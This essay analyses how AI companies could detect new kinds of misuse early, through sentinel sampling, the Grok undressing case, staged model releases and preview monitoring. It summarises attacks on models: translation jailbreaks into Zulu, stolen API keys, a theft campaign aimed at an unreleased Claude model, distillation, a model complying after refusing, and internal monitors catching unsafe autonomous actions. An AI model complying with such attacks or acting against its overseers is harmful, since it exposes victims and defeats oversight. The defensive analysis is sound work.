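Google publishes these findings about every three months. On November 5, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in real operations sometime in the previous year. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the last quarter of 2025, so the activity it described was between six weeks and four and a half months old at publication.

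### What 832 banned accounts can and cannot show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned hacking accounts, a much larger sample than the case reports provide. Automated safeguards or investigators had found the accounts, and Anthropic banned them between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers do not say how many banned accounts they left out for lack of detail, so the share they studied is unknown.

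For each account, the researchers summarized its activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and gave the user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The researchers added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. A high score therefore indicates a worrying account but does not mean that its attacks are likely to succeed.

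Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. The typical user tried 16 techniques in each half, but in the second half users asked for somewhat less help with preparing malware and more with work inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier uses, although they accept that better detection may have contributed.

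Better detection could in fact explain the whole rise. Suppose there are 900 malicious accounts in each half of the year, and a third of them are always higher-risk:

| | Higher-risk accounts | Lower-risk accounts | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious accounts, in either half | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half | 30 (10%) | 60 (10%) | 33% |
| Caught in the second half | 75 (25%) | 60 (10%) | 56% |

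In this example, the company has become two and a half times as good at catching serious attackers, while the attackers haven't changed.

That is a large improvement, but the timing makes it plausible. The two halves meet in September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. By late August, Anthropic had begun building a classifier for the kind of data extortion it had found in June, and after the espionage campaign it improved its classifiers for hacking in general. Both changes should mainly have helped it catch serious intrusions. The shift in techniques doesn't resolve the question, because it comes from the same accounts and the same change in detection would also produce it.

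The study may also understate the rise, if the most capable attackers learned to hide during the year. To tell these possibilities apart, Anthropic could run its latest detectors on a random sample of conversations from both halves of the year, as far as it still has them. The study also doesn't give figures for how long accounts were active before they were banned, so it cannot fill the gaps in the case reports.

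### Which cases get published

Companies publish only a small and unusual selection of the misuse they detect. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, and says they are not typical.

Selective publication affects any conclusion about which detection methods work. Suppose classifiers catch 900 routine cases and investigators catch 100 unusual ones. If the company publishes 1% of the routine cases and 20% of the unusual ones, readers will see nine cases from classifiers and 20 from investigators. Investigators would seem to have made about 70% of the discoveries when they made only 10%. Anthropic's investigators found five of the nine operations, but for this reason that share is not a reliable measure of how misuse usually comes to light.

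Published durations could also be too long or too short as a guide to misuse in general. If a monthly review has a one-in-five chance of detecting an active operation, it will catch 20% of operations that last one month and 87% of those that last nine, so long operations will be overrepresented among those caught. But an operation that investigators never find may run longer than any they catch.

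Which countries appear in the reports depends partly on where investigators look and who sends them tips. In June 2025, OpenAI described ten cases with likely links to China, Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran. A country's absence from such a list might mean that little misuse starts there, or that nobody at the company reads the language used there.

Anthropic came closer to a fair sample when it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The review resembled a sentinel site because it covered a defined group over a defined period and counted harmless cases. If Anthropic had also reported how many of the 35 were worrying and repeated the review every few months, outsiders could have seen whether the problem was growing.

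### Would a sentinel site have found them sooner?

For each of the ten operations, the last column gives a place where closer monitoring might have helped. These are judgements based on the published evidence, since no company has tested them.

| Operation | Possible sentinel site | Evidence | Sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group | None needed | The ban came before the first prompt | No |
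| Data extortion | Heavy users of the coding agent | An ad hoc search was enough to find it | Probably |
| Campaign against Vietnam | Security-related work in Chinese | Nine months of activity, mainly in Chinese | Probably |
| Malware developer | Security-related work in Russian | Clio found the developer, but at an unknown date | Cannot tell |
| Autonomous espionage | Accounts with the most sustained automated use | Persistence triggered detection | Possibly |
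| "No Bell" propaganda | Political writing about African countries | Meta provided the lead, with the text already on Facebook | Possibly |
| Harassment campaigns linked to Chinese police | Users whose requests the model has refused | The user returned two weeks after a refusal | Possibly |
| Lone hacktivist | Customers whose keys have leaked | A month of activity on stolen keys | Probably |
| Risky virus research | Biology requests that arrive through resellers | A classifier caught one request, but the platform hid others behind zero retention | Cannot tell |
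| AI-developed software exploit | Criminals' own programs | Google found it there | Not at an AI company |

The campaign against Vietnam is the strongest case because Anthropic reports how long it lasted. A monthly review of the right traffic, with the same one-in-five chance of noticing the campaign each time, would have had about an even chance of finding it within three months. Anthropic's investigators eventually found it through an ad hoc search, which is also how they found the data extortion. A regular search of the same traffic would probably have found the campaign sooner, even with no better detector.

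Heavy use of coding agents looks like a promising place to look for hackers. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 accounts had misused Claude Code. This would be more persuasive if they had also given the share of ordinary customers who use it. The accounts would be concentrated there if that share were 20%, for example, but not if it were 80%. Risk scores were about the same whichever product people used, so even if the coding agent is a good place to find hackers, it may not be a good place to find the most dangerous ones.

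Two cases support following up refusals. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. A company can learn from a refusal that someone wants to do something harmful, often before they have done it. But OpenAI may already have been watching the Chinese user in October, so following up the refusal might not have saved any time.

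New accounts would be a less reliable place to watch for misuse than they seem. A group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop military drone software began the project in mid-May 2026, but had created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026. A company that watched each account closely for its first month would have seen nothing wrong. Eight of the group's nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work.

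All these judgements are made with hindsight. Before anyone knew that an operator was writing in French on an English-speaking customer's key, the company would have had hundreds of equally reasonable places to look, and reading the wrong ones closely would have used up the investigators' time. For a fairer test, a company could list its sentinel sites beforehand, do the same amount of reading on a random sample, and record which of the two turned up each new pattern first.

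The ten cases also provide little evidence about misuse in languages with few speakers. The only languages the companies name are Chinese, Russian, English and French, and investigators are most likely to be able to read what people write in those.

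## Do small markets and less-used languages give early warning?

The companies' reports rarely give start dates, so they can't show whether misuse appears earlier in some countries than in others. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is easier to study because it answers questions publicly on the social network X. In 2025 users began asking it to undress women in photos, and anyone could see the requests and the pictures. Kenyans complained about this in early May, almost eight months before it became a worldwide scandal.

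### From Nairobi to everywhere

- April 4, 2025: Keverenge (2025), in *Kenyans are turning X into an AI playground with Grok and Perplexity*, described how eagerly Kenyans were putting hard questions to chatbots on X, especially about politics.
- Early May: Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* reported that users were having Grok undress women in photos, and that many Kenyans were furious. Another Kenyan news outlet, The Standard, also covered the outrage.
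- May 6: The US news site 404 Media picked up the story after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. X did not immediately answer the site's questions, according to Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. At this point dozens of users seemed to be making such requests, and the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya, as Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, noted.
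- Later in May: Grok started refusing these requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.
- Late May or June: DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, found that the requests were becoming normal on X. One altered picture had 121,700 views by May 24.
- July: Nigerians had been reporting the accounts behind the requests in large numbers. X repeatedly replied that the accounts broke no rules, according to TechCabal's *The men undressing women with X’s Grok*.
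- October 14: Grok was still posting such pictures in Nigeria within minutes of a request, and X rarely removed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Nigerian Men Are Using AI To Digitally Undress Women* (2025).
- December 31: Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, days after X had given users a new way to edit photos. Requests exploded.
- January 8, 2026: X limited Grok's image creation there to paying users. The following week it barred requests to Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

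*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), is the source for the last two dates, but not for the new editing feature. According to the investigation, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold increase.

There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexual. The *Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days, or at least 41% of everything it posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days and counted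 men and children as well. It classed 12,995 of them as sexual, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies about three million sexual images among the 4.6 million Grok made in that time.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented. Some users were altering photos of themselves, as Musk did, but many of the women plainly had not agreed.

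### How regulators responded

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks of the surge beginning, and a Brazilian member of congress reported Grok to federal prosecutors, according to Fortune (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on January 16. All three had restored access by February 1.

Formal decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation on January 12. It reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken its legal duties only in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing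 rules. A new EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### X knew, but did not stop it

Both lags defined at the start were short in this case. Ordinary users recognised the misuse as soon as they saw it, and X heard about it in May from journalists and from women who reported the posts. Yet X didn't bar the pictures until mid-January, 36 weeks after 404 Media's article. Neither a better detector nor a team of investigators in Nairobi would have shortened that wait.

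X's rules may explain some of the delay. From the beginning, Grok refused to make anyone fully nude and produced pictures of them in underwear or swimwear instead. X's policy on non-consensual nudity gives two examples of severe violations: photos taken up someone's clothes, and a person's face placed on a naked body. DUBAWA argues that the Grok pictures also violated this policy. But a moderator who followed the examples literally could have let them through, and X told one of the women that the post broke no rules. Her followers got the account that requested the picture suspended, but it was back within minutes. A classifier trained to enforce the same policy would probably have missed these pictures too, however sensitive it was to nudity.

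It is unclear how long Grok's refusals in May lasted. The Nigerian reports from July and October suggest they were patchy or short-lived, although some of the incidents TechCabal describes may date from before the change. However, a November 2025 report by a coalition of Kenyan campaign groups noted that Grok did not initially respond to certain requests of this kind, while X tolerated pictures users had made with other undressing tools. In Internet Without Borders' *From Dublin to Nairobi* (2026), the coalition describes Grok's later compliance as a new threshold. Perhaps Grok refused some wordings and accepted others. Either way, X had a partial fix by the end of May and evidently did not keep checking whether it worked.

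X's safety teams also repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to heise online's *Media report*, which covers the same investigation. These claims come from a handful of insiders, most of them former employees, but they fit the public record, in which X received complaints for months and changed little.

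EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentions Grok as a risk, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee a remedy either. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements, some of which used AI-generated likenesses of public figures. Meta had identified this risk in its first annual assessment, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the next three. The finding is provisional, and Meta can still contest it.

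### Was Kenya an early warning?

The dates make Kenya look like an ideal sentinel site, but several details weaken the case.

Kenya may not have been first. Citizen Digital, citing the website Android Kenya, reported that people in India were doing the same thing. India is one of X's largest markets, so the practice may have started in a large country and a small one at about the same time. Journalists also don't always report events in the order they happen. Kenya has an active press and many outspoken X users, and either could have made the misuse visible there sooner.

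Kenya's size may also have had little to do with it. If Keverenge is right that Kenyans had taken to Grok with unusual enthusiasm, more of them would have been experimenting with it in public. That would be a reason to watch places where use of a feature per person is high, whatever the market's size. However, Keverenge was describing what he saw on X, without usage figures, and he added that people elsewhere were doing the same.

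The practice also did not spread steadily from Kenya to the rest of the world. If 50 people had been doing it on May 6 and their number had doubled every week, they would have outnumbered X's 586 million users by the middle of October. Growth must have been much slower, or stalled, before the sudden jump at the end of December. That jump followed a new editing feature and a post by one of the most widely followed people in the world, and it might well have happened even if nobody in Kenya had made such a request.

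The case also provides no evidence about less-used languages, because the requests quoted in the Kenyan and Nigerian reports are in plain English, which X's moderators and classifiers should have handled better than any other language.

The Kenyan reports showed in May that Grok would undress real people on request and post the result under their own photos. Nobody could have used the reports to predict a surge on December 31, but X could have written its January rule in May and tested the new editing feature against it. I think the reports were still a useful early warning.

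### Cases of other kinds

Ukraine was the first known target of another new pattern. In July 2025 its government's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, warned of malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but this program used a language model to generate them while it ran. The model was Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accessed through the hosting site Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the program to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, and reported in November 2025 that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

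Ukraine is a good place to watch because new tools appear there early and are examined closely. Russia, a capable attacker, tries them there first because it is at war with the country, and Ukrainian defenders examine suspicious files with unusual care. These reasons have little to do with Ukraine's size. The California border clinics also combined exposure with thorough testing. PROMPTSPY, the Android malware that queries Gemini, has since used the same idea as the Russians, but it is unknown whether its developers copied them or thought of it themselves.

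The evidence of this misuse was on the victims' computers, so an AI company that wants early warning from Ukraine needs a working relationship with the people who defend those computers. Monitoring requests in a particular language would not have revealed the misuse, because the requests came from software and went to a model that its developer does not control once others host it.

The best-known election case is from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost, and commentators abroad soon described the election as the first that a deepfake had swung.

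*Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) argues that this claim overstates what one recording could do and neglects other influences, including voters' low trust in institutions and Slovak politicians who spread disinformation themselves. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. That uncertainty matters less for early warning, because a sentinel site only has to reveal that people are using a technique. But a company or government could be badly misled if it judges how urgent a pattern is by its first reported effects.

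A fake recording of the Chicago mayoral candidate Paul Vallas circulated just before the city's election in February 2023, seven months before the Slovak recording. The Slovak recording became famous because it seemed to have worked. Few people outside Chicago remember the Vallas recording, perhaps because he came first in that round of voting.

Some patterns of misuse begin in large markets. In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the American singer Taylor Swift spread on the message board 4chan and on X, where one post reportedly had more than 47 million views before its removal. Microsoft then changed its image generator to prevent similar abuse. This happened 15 months before the Kenyan complaints, so X already had good reason to expect that people would use image tools to make sexual images of real people. The Kenyan complaints added evidence that X's own chatbot would produce them.

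| Pattern | Early place | Did a small market come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing women with Grok | Kenya, and reportedly India | Uncertain |
| Malware that queries a language model | Ukraine | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Fake recordings just before an election | Chicago, then Slovakia | No |
| Viral sexual deepfakes of a celebrity on X | United States | No |

Four cases chosen for their fame cannot settle the question, but they do not suggest that small markets usually lead.

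### Local patterns that stay local

People remember Kenya because the practice later spread. A fair test would also count the local patterns that never went anywhere, and these seldom make international news. Suppose that researchers kept a complete record for a year and found the following:

| | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|
| New local patterns | 100 | 400 |
| Patterns that later spread worldwide | 5 | 20 |
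| Share that spread | 5% | 5% |

A pattern from a small market would be no more likely to spread than any other. Of the 100 alarms from small markets, 95 would have been about patterns that never spread, though a journalist looking back could still write five striking stories about small countries where a new misuse appeared early. If small markets also had a fifth of all users, they would not be producing more than their share of patterns.

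Small markets could still be worth watching in this example, because finding a pattern confined to one group takes far less reading there than in worldwide traffic. But the same would be true of a single product or customer type.

How many false leads a company should tolerate depends on how much money and legitimate use it would lose by acting on them. Suppose a fix costs $100,000 and a pattern that spreads worldwide does $10 million of damage. Even if only 5% of local patterns spread, each fix avoids an average of $500,000 in damage, so the company should fix all of them. X took about two weeks in January to announce a rule against undressing real people, and few legitimate users would have missed the feature. A company would need stronger evidence before blocking a popular and mostly harmless use. This calculation also leaves out local harm, which was serious for the women in Kenya and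 Nigeria whether or not anyone elsewhere copied the pattern.

A company could measure how often new local patterns spread by recording every one when its investigators first notice it, before they know whether it will spread, and checking after six and twelve months whether it has appeared elsewhere. It would have to look equally hard in large markets, or the comparison would mean little.

### Why the best place to look can be the hardest to see

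A better reason to watch less-used languages is that safeguards often work badly in them, so a request that fails in English may work in another language. Developers have fewer examples of harmful text to train on in Zulu than in English, and fewer colleagues who can check the results.

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests from English and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several less-used languages succeeded with 79%. Today's models are far better at these languages, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but they show how large the gap between languages can be before a developer looks for it.

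The detectors have the same weakness, because they learn from the same kind of data. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, on prompts in ten languages, most of them Southeast Asian. Its success rate in catching unsafe prompts was 9% lower than in English, and 18% lower for prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When OpenAI replaced its moderation classifier in September 2024, it reported that performance had improved 6.4 times in Telugu and 5.6 times in Bengali. These languages have roughly 100 million and 250 million speakers, so the old classifier must have worked very poorly for many people.

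Human moderators are also scarce outside the main languages. X's first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, listed 2,294 moderators who worked in English, 81 in German, 52 in French and one each in Dutch and Polish. All five are languages of the EU, where regulators require such figures. X closed its only African office soon after Musk bought the company in 2022, and its trust and safety staff has shrunk by about 30% since then, according to TechCabal. Jessica Eni, a Nigerian policy specialist who joined the mass reporting, told TechCabal that platforms do not recognise abuse that depends on Nigerian memes and slang. Because Nigerian slang is often a form of English, a count of moderators by language would not reveal this gap.

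A weak detector can also hide the places where misuse is most common. Suppose a company screens a million conversations in each of two languages:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 10% |
| Cases flagged | 5 | 4 |

Swahili has four times as much misuse as English, but the company's figures make it look slightly safer. If managers follow those figures, they will assign investigators to English. The company will then find more English cases and use them to improve the English detector, which will widen the gap between the two languages. For a pattern that doubles every week, the lower sensitivity alone would delay detection in Swahili by about 16 days.

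A company can correct for this if it knows the detector's sensitivity in each language. Dividing the number of flagged cases by the sensitivity recovers the true figures of 10 and 40, although an estimate from four cases is very rough. To measure sensitivity, the company could have native speakers write realistic examples of known misuse, mix them into ordinary conversations and count how many the detector catches. Machine translations of English examples are cheaper but would lack the slang that makes real cases hard to recognise.

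Another option is to have a capable model summarise each conversation in English before anyone classifies it. Clio works this way, and it sorted harmless conversations almost as well in Georgian as in English. A mistranslated euphemism could matter much more in harmful conversations.

Using complaints from the public may be the cheapest remedy. In Kenya and Nigeria, people who knew the language and the slang recognised the misuse without any detector and reported it to X without being paid. A company could count complaints by country, send a sample to a reviewer who knows the local slang, and have someone senior recheck a decision that no rule was broken when many people object to it. Reading the complaints that members of a small language group choose to send also raises far fewer questions of privacy and fairness than monitoring the group closely.

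## Can early-access users and launch periods give early warning?

If a new kind of misuse depends on a new model or feature, the company chooses who can try that model or feature first, though it can't choose which country the misuse will start in. The leading AI companies now release their most capable models in stages, starting with their own staff. Each stage gives the company a sentinel site with a known start date and a list of members.

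### What each stage could reveal

A staged release is mainly meant to limit harm while the company fixes problems. It also helps with monitoring, because the company can study what one group does before admitting a larger, less familiar one.

| Stage | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | What the model can do, and whether it misbehaves without anyone asking it to | What strangers would want from it |
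| Invited testers | Ways around the safeguards, and harms that specialists can imagine | Harms nobody thought to test, and how common any of them would be |
| Verified professionals | What the model makes possible in skilled hands, on real work | People who would fail the checks, unless they steal an account |
| Paying users | Real misuse, including misuse of stolen cards and keys | Misuse that pays only when access is free |
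| Everyone | Misuse at full scale and in every language | Little, but the warning comes too late to hold back the launch |

The groups may also get different products. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and limits Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, but both use the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Monitoring Mythos users can therefore show what the model can do, but not how well Fable's safeguards will hold up against the public.

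### Testers and launch-day searches

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers tried successive versions of it over several months. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Coverage of each language was thin, with only two or three testers per language if each worked in only one. Such a group might notice that a safeguard fails in Bengali, but OpenAI could not learn from it how many Bengali speakers would exploit the failure.

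In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It had tested the feature beforehand but accepted that it could not foresee every risk. After the launch, it used a model to find conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and ran Clio, its system for grouping similar conversations, on a large sample of them. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against some accounts.

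In the months before the US elections that November, Anthropic did the same with conversations about American politics and voting. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Staff examined the suspicious ones more closely, sometimes by running Clio again, and removed some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

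The election search therefore mostly found a kind of misuse that Anthropic had already defined. The researchers do not describe the harms they found in the computer-use launch or how long it took to find them. Both cases show that a company can organise a search around a date, but not that the search will find something new.

### Verified professionals

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A wider release followed on June 9. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, subscribers to several Claude plans could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, while Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved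 biology researchers.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users only. Daybreak Blue members use AI to find and patch software flaws, while Daybreak Red members get more advanced models for simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test. GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers in November.

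These customers accept closer monitoring in return. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when someone asks for high-risk work, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

Programmes like these also let providers consider who is making a request when its content doesn't reveal intent. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The same work could have produced painkillers or poisons, and the company's classifiers let most of it through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

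### Reviews between stages

A staged release gives early warning only if someone checks the results of each stage before starting the next. In November 2026, OpenAI described a process that requires this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), each model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to outside users.

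During research, OpenAI monitors everything its most capable models do and gives them no live internet access. Before employees can use a model more widely, the company tests whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use the model, which can access the internet and company systems, and OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools. Before a public release, it examines the alerts from that internal use. It has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time.

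The first two stages, research and internal use, mainly concern what the model might do by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts containment under research, alignment testing under internal use, and protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" under external release. Internal alerts can warn that a model will break into a system it was told to leave alone, but they are unlikely to reveal misuse such as pension fraud, because OpenAI's engineers are not trying to commit fraud.

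Outside assessors could help with one weakness of this design. OpenAI has invited the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations could test the monitors by planting realistic examples of misuse, much as native speakers could test a detector in their own language.

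### What the companies keep, and who can read it

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 launched. It covers every platform that offers the models, including other companies' cloud services. The rule changed retention for business customers who previously had zero retention. Consumer subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

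Even when the conversations are kept, nobody at Anthropic can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. This protects customers, but it also prevents the close reading that makes a sentinel clinic useful. At such a clinic, a doctor examines patients before anyone knows something is wrong. Here, a model would have to do the first reading, as it does when Anthropic reviews one user's conversations together.

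Business customers disliked the retention rule, and Anthropic relaxed it in less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's current terms offer temporary zero retention only for the Fable models, although the headline also names Mythos. The smaller, vetted group that uses Mythos is still under the stricter rule, which helps monitoring.

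OpenAI met similar resistance. In late October it told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that their work would train a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training, but that the company could use the data for safety purposes. The distinction matters for a sentinel site because security researchers who distrust the terms may take their most interesting work elsewhere, and that work is the most likely to reveal what a new model can do.

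### How long must a preview last?

Suppose a preview has *n* users, and each has a chance *h* per day of doing something that belongs to a particular misuse pattern. On average the group produces *n* × *h* cases a day. As in the sampling formula, the company has a 95% chance of at least one find by the time it should have made three on average. If a detector with sensitivity Se and a lag of λ days checks every conversation, the preview must last:

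T = 3 / (Se × *n* × *h*) + λ

Unlike the earlier formula, this one assumes that the pattern stays equally common throughout, which is reasonable if preview users work separately and do not copy each other. With a perfect detector and no lag, the required times are roughly as follows:

| Users who do it in a given month | 200 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
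| 1 in 100 | 45 days | 9 days | 1 day | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 months | 3 months | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 years | 2½ years | 3 months | 1 day |

A detector that recognises only half of the cases doubles these times.

A small preview is therefore good at revealing things that many of its users do, such as finding flaws in software, but almost useless for detecting rare misuse. Mythos Preview had been with its first partners for about two months when Fable 5 went on sale. If 1,000 people used a preview for two months and perfect monitoring found no cases of a particular kind of misuse, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 670 such users would do it in a given month. Among a million users, that could still mean up to about 1,500 cases a month.

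Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume any user might eventually exploit the model. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 is a fraudster who would exploit it, and nobody else would. A preview of 1,000 randomly chosen people has about a 10% chance of including a fraudster, whether it lasts a week or a year. It would need 30,000 people for a 95% chance. If identity checks kept out nine fraudsters in ten, it would need 300,000, which is probably too many for a limited preview.

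After a general launch, the difficulty is instead picking out misuse from everything else users do. With a million users, even a one-in-10,000 pattern appears within about a day, but the company has no earlier figures for a new feature to compare it with. It could get a comparison by giving the feature to a random tenth of its users first. Suppose a million people have the feature and nine million do not, and investigators find 60 fraudulent accounts in the first group and 90 in the second. The rate is 60 per million with the feature and 10 per million without it, so a holiday or a news story is unlikely to explain the difference. Fraudsters might seek out accounts that have the feature, which would exaggerate the difference but would also be useful for the company to know.

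### Vetted users are the wrong people to watch, or are they?

An objection to relying on early access is that a company chooses verified professionals because it expects them not to misuse the model. If they don't misuse it, the company learns that its checks work, but very little about what will happen once everyone else has access.

The objection is right about frequency, but early access can still show what a model makes possible, because finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it begin with the same work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure when the company announced the model's release to Glasswing partners. OpenAI's latest models have found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The companies could learn from such findings, without any crime taking place, that criminals would want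 these models. They could then prepare detectors and restrictions for that danger before a wider release. A less obvious danger, such as a new kind of fraud, might never come up in a security team's work.

People who were not invited also try to get early access. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. The group then turned to the AI industry, starting with a vendor whose automated system for evaluating AI held keys to several providers' models. It stole the keys and used them to continue its attacks. In a follow-on campaign, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

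The case suggests checking early-access accounts for the same signs of intrusion that reveal stolen customer keys. Vetting makes this easier because the company knows who each user is and what they normally do. The accounts of testing firms and other suppliers need the same attention, since the group targeted those companies as well as Anthropic. But the evidence presumably came from the group's use of older Claude models, because Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its newest ones. A company that had moved all its investigators to the preview might have missed the group trying to break in.

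The campaign also moved too fast for a weekly review, which would have found it only after it was over. The group attacked an average of seven or eight companies a day. If the first victims had recognised the attack and alerted the others within a day, more than twenty companies would have had advance warning.

### Why were there no cases on the newest models?

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on answers from a competitor's model. We can read the near-absence of Fable and Mythos in three ways.

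The first is that the safeguards worked. The distillation case is good evidence that they deterred one determined group. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled their results. They continued with the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

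Fable's design may also make its record look cleaner than it is. At launch, the system could block sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Forrester reports that Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions. An attacker could have started with Fable and received the useful answers from Opus. Anthropic might count such cases as misuse of Opus in its report.

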